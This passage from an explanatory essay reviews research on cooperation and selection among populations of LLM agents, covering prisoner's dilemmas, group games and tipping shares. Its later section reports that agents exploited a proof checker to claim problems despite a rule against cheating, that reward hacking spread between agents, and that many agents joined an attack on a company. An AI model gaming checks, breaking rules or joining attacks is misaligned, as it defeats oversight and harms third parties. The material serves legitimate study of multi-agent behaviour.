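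Each population had 12 agents, all using the same model and prompt. Each agent had a fixed attitude and drew a random strategy with that attitude for each match. After every agent had played every other agent, a copy of one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, replaced an agent picked at random. This process repeated until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

When populations started with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, the aggressive attitude took over in 4% to 19% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. When they started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, it took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. Both models therefore seemed better at writing cooperative strategies than aggressive ones.

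The average payoffs per round allow an estimate of the tipping share. With ChatGPT-4o and the direct prompt, two cooperative agents earned 3.00 each and two aggressive agents 1.81 each. When the two kinds met, the aggressive agent earned 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55. In a large population of these two kinds, where x is the cooperative share, cooperative agents earn more if

3.00x + 1.55(1 − x) > 2.09x + 1.81(1 − x),

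which holds when x is above 22%.

The share is higher in a population of 12, because a cooperative agent has one fewer cooperative partner than an aggressive agent. With eight aggressive agents at the start, both sides earned about 1.94 per round. The experiment happened to start almost exactly at the tipping point, and the aggressive attitude won 66% of the runs, as often as chance would predict. Willis and colleagues also concluded from the results that a minority of one third gives neither side an advantage.

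Tit-for-tat needs only about 0.05% of a population to beat constant defectors in a game this long. The gap arises because agents told to be aggressive did not always defect. They cooperated with one another in 30% of rounds, which raised their payoff well above the 1 that constant defectors earn together and made them much harder to displace. Cooperative agents also helped them in 37% of rounds but got help from them in only 26%. If the agents kept to these rates in the running example, the threshold would be 14%.

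In another set of runs, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Aggressive agents then did no better than the others against any opponent, yet they generally took over more often. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide deliberate exploitation. Another, simpler reason is that noise narrowed the differences in earnings, so luck decided more of the runs and the results moved closer to the starting shares.

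### The same test on newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table combines the two studies. The first figure in each cell is the tipping share, calculated as above, ignoring neutral agents. The second is how often the aggressive attitude took over from a two-thirds majority in runs without noise.

| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt | Self-criticism prompt |
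|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 22%; 66% | any share; 35% | any share; 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9%; 36% | any share; 41% | any share; 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | any share; 12% | any share; 32% | any share; 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | any share; 24% | 28%; 65% | 2%; 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | any share; 36% | 23%; 60% | any share; 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | any share; 22% | any share; 46% | any share; 28% |

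In 13 of the 18 cases, cooperative agents earned more than aggressive ones whatever the mix of the two. Even so, the aggressive attitude won most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the self-criticism prompt, because the two kinds earned nearly the same. Selection was therefore weak, and the larger group usually won by luck. A threshold shows which kind selection favors but not how strongly, and in a population of 12 the strength matters just as much.

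A takeover by agents labelled aggressive can also be fairly harmless. After self-criticism, aggressive Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 2.43 each when playing one another, not far below the 3 they would get from full cooperation. Aggressive GPT-5.4 Mini agents under the direct prompt scored 1.02, almost the same as agents that always defect. The results give both kinds of population the same label.

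Noise again made aggressive takeovers more common. When runs started with an aggressive majority, takeovers occurred in 52% to 77% of them, and only two of the 12 combinations of model and prompt were clearly above the 67% expected by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the provider predicted outcomes better than the model's generation did, but he warns against treating the provider as the cause. Each provider's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences in coding may have affected the results. Google's two models also differed from each other. In runs with the direct prompt and an even start, the aggressive attitude won 2% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

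### Hundreds of agents in groups

In the experiments above, agents met in pairs, so each could respond to its own partner. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups instead in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games, half under a "Collective" instruction to serve the group and half under a "Selfish" one.

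In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and shared equally among the group. In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, members draw on a common stock that regrows if they show restraint but can run out permanently if they take too much. All three games last 20 rounds, and agents see only how many others cooperated, not which ones.

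The simulated population had 512 users, who began with different choices of model and instruction. The models came from three developers. In each generation, a user compared payoffs with one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% at equal payoffs and rose to 73% at the largest possible gap in the other user's favor. A user who switched received a fresh strategy from the copied model and instruction.

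| Game | Users choosing Collective, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users choosing Collective, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is measured on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best). In groups of 64, agents given the Selfish instruction dominated every game. GPT-5.4 Mini agents with that instruction made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game.

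This fits the earlier calculation for groups. In this public goods game, agents that contribute only while everyone else does would need to make up about 30% of the population in groups of four and 95% in groups of 64. Gemini's Collective strategies came close to that strict rule. Claude's and GPT's were more tolerant and resembled a rule of contributing as long as one of three other members does.

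Cooperators are also more likely to be grouped only with each other by chance when groups are small. If half the users choose Collective, one in 16 groups of four contains only Collective users, and they earn more than most Selfish users do. A group of 64 would practically never contain only Collective users.

When Willis and colleagues varied the mix without any copying, welfare in the public goods game collapsed for Claude and GPT once the Collective share fell to around 40%. At that point, there were too few contributors to sustain conditional strategies. The 40% figure measures welfare, so it doesn't show whether Collective users earned more than Selfish ones above that share.

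Zúñiga Bolívar sees a tension between these results and his own, in which cooperation usually survived. He leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains the difference. The number of agents in each encounter seems a more likely explanation, because cooperation did much better in groups of four than in groups of 64 under the same copying rule and in the same population of 512.

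### Meeting a shared target

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also used a collective-risk game, but let the models choose each move. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, there is a known probability that everyone loses the units they kept. An equal share of the target is 20 units, and contributing it is worthwhile for the group only if the risk is above 50%.

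The table shows groups of six copies of one model, with payoffs averaged over 11 levels of risk. The best possible average is 25.5.

| Model | Average contribution when the risk is zero | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
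| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, when contributing helps nobody. This looks more like a habit of paying a fair share than concern for the group. When told that only their own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk but still contributed about 20 each at a risk of 10%.

Huynh and colleagues then grouped every pair of models in every proportion. Players saw what each player had contributed but had to infer what sort of partner it was. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas all-Gemini groups always reached it. Groups with Grok could make up the shortfall because Grok contributes more than its share.

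Within a group, whoever contributes least earns most, whether the group succeeds or fails. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which players copy higher earners and new models rarely appear. In a population of six, which always played as one group, copying favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. In a population of 30 whose members formed random groups, copying favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%, and Qwen at 10%.

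A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that Gemini players always pay 20, Qwen players pay 18, and any group containing a Qwen player fails. At a risk of 90%, a Gemini player in a failed group keeps an average of 2 and a Qwen player 2.2. But a Gemini player in a group with no Qwen players keeps 20. When everyone plays in one group, this never helps Gemini, because both models share every failure. In a large population it does, and Gemini earns more on average if

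2 + 18g⁵ > 2.2,

where g is Gemini's share of the population. The tipping share is 41%. It rises to 63% at a risk of 50% and 98% at a risk of 10%. Allowing for the 11 successes in 30 games with a single Qwen player lowers the first two figures to about 29% and 54%.

These shares are far above the 5.6% that tit-for-tat needs in a ten-round game between two players. A Gemini player can't withhold anything from only the Qwen player, and it learns of the final shortfall only after the game ends. The ranking of the models is also less certain than the mechanism, because it changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five models.

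### Stakes and the evolutionary prediction

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares how models behave with the behavior that would survive selection. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, in five languages. Across 10,000 games, the experimenters multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Each agent saw the history of moves and was instructed to be cooperative or selfish, but couldn't see its partner's instruction.

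Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the game unchanged, so a player that cares only about payoffs should act the same way whatever the multiplier. But in a finite population whose members copy each other based on payoffs, larger stakes have the same effect as stronger selection. Han and colleagues calculated the result for a population of agents that always defect, always cooperate, play tit-for-tat or play win-stay lose-shift. All four types coexisted when the stakes were tiny, but constant defectors took over almost completely when the stakes were large.

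Across the language models as a group, play resembling constant defection became less common as stakes rose. The evolutionary model predicted the opposite under all 80 parameter settings tested. At factors of 0.25 and above, such play accounted for 26% to 31% of cases, compared with a predicted 45% to 100%. The reversal came mainly from GPT, whose cooperation rates ranged from 44% to 68%, and Grok, whose rates ranged from 27% to 91%. Gemini shifted away from unconditional cooperation as stakes grew.

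This doesn't refute the evolutionary model. As Han and colleagues note, that model describes selection among rules, but the agents in the experiment were fixed, and nobody copied or replaced them. If larger stakes make some models more cooperative and also make their owners quicker to copy higher earners, the result depends on how often the owners reconsider.

### Who meets whom, and what they know

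No agent in these experiments was told its partner's disposition before play began, so the agents had to rely on records or on what happened during the game.

| Study | Different models in one population? | What an agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | no | the recipient's recent behaviour and wealth |
| Willis and colleagues, pairs | no | all earlier moves in the match |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | no | all earlier moves in the match |
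| Willis and colleagues, groups | yes, three models | how many others cooperated |
| Han and colleagues | no | all earlier moves, but not the partner's instruction |
| Huynh and colleagues | yes, two at a time | what every player has contributed |

Only two of the studies mix models, and they are also the only two in which agents meet in groups. There is therefore little evidence on the case closest to the running example, in which agents from different developers meet in pairs and owners copy the successful ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's open-source games come closest to letting agents know what kind of agent they face, since each could read the other's program, but all the agents ran on the same model.

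### Identical copies that act as different types

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment Google DeepMind ran in 2026, in which the mix of types appeared without any copying of agents. One hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs, and were told not to cheat. Only the first accepted proof of each problem counted.

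After almost an hour, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker. Over the next 27 minutes, a way to exploit it spread through the library and private messages, according to passages of DeepMind's paper quoted in Import AI (2026). The agents used this exploit to claim the other 34 problems.

Kumari reports that 9% of the agents became cheats and another 5% joined them after first keeping to the rules. Another 24% became whistleblowers, who warned others, filed complaints or proposed repairs, and 62% never noticed the cheating. Of the 38 agents that took a side, 24 opposed the cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that the paper is a case study and that nobody had set out to test cheating, so the proportions could differ in another run.

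The agents shared the same model and the same rule against cheating, yet they came to act as different types. Differences in what they had read and which problems they had lost to others can explain part of this. Some honest agents began cheating after they saw the checker accept false proofs. Another agent found out how to get false proofs accepted after losing a hard problem, but reported the flaw instead of using it. These agents would need different labels in a formal model, although they may have been indistinguishable before the flaw appeared.

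This weakens the idea that a population of identical copies must be all defectors or all cooperators. Such a population was the possible exception to Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem that a few independent defectors are enough to end cooperation in a large anonymous population. If copies can become defectors separately, depending on what happens to them, the number of defectors may vary smoothly even when no owner instructs them to defect.

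The whistleblowers could recognise the cheats but couldn't penalise them. They couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody was monitoring their complaints in real time. A conditional cooperator in the donation game can at least withhold its help, but the whistleblowers had no help to withhold, because the cheats took problems from a common pool and needed nothing from them. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, DeepMind's paper recommends graduated sanctions and open, monitored channels, on the grounds that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones.

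Cheating has spread much further in other settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that 94% of agents broke a rule after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. After a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose by 77 percentage points to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by 41 points to 58%.

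Cooperation among agents can do harm. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

### Does copying by payoff describe AI agents?

Vallinder and Hughes argue that AI agents meet the three conditions for evolution. Agents vary because they run on different models and prompts. Behaviour passes from one model to its successor, or from agent to agent through what they read. Users and companies favour agents that do their tasks better.

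The last step is the weakest for this question. Firms buy agents for their accuracy, speed and price, and what an agent earns from dealing with other agents may be a small part of its value. An agent that is slightly worse at choosing partners can still spread because it writes better code. This affects cooperation much as a low intensity of selection would.

Willis and colleagues accept that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching and all other preferences unrelated to payoff, and they present its results as a sign of risks rather than a forecast. The trouble of switching is easy to add to the running example. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, conditional cooperators earn 1.2x − 0.2 more per meeting than defectors, which gives the threshold of 17%. If owners change their agent only when they would gain more than 0.2 per meeting, conditional cooperators spread only above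 a share of 33%. Below that, no owner switches in either direction, because conditional cooperators never earn more than 0.2 less than defectors, even when they are very rare. A small group of conditional cooperators can therefore survive among defectors without clustering, though it can't grow by itself.

Developers change the mix in larger steps. Suppose p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, where the threshold is 37.5%, and half of all agents are conditional cooperators. Two fifths of these run on one developer's model. If an update makes that model defect, the share of conditional cooperators drops from 50% to 30% in a day, without any owner having compared payoffs, and the remaining ones now earn less than defectors. An update in the other direction could lift a population over the threshold just as quickly, whereas evolution from a few mutants might never get it there.

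Even when owners copy successful agents, they may not copy the disposition behind the success. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, a user learns another user's model and instruction but not the strategy the model wrote. Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Qwen cooperated less when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish, at every level of stakes. A firm that copied a successful cooperative instruction from another model to Qwen could make its agent less cooperative.

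The rivals that owners compare themselves with also matter. If a firm looks only at the rivals its agents deal with, it sees that whoever contributed least did best, as in Huynh and colleagues' population of six. If it looks across many separate markets, it can see that groups of cooperators earn more. Huynh and colleagues cite related work by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026), in which prompts became uncooperative when individual agents competed but stayed cooperative when whole groups competed. A company that runs a team of agents and judges it by the team's total output would be selecting at the group level.

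Copying by payoff may describe agents better when they do the copying themselves. In DeepMind's experiment, agents saw what the checker accepted, and some adopted it within minutes, without a buyer choosing a product or a developer retraining a model. But most of the agents that took a side refused to copy a method that was plainly winning, so they were not copying by payoff alone.
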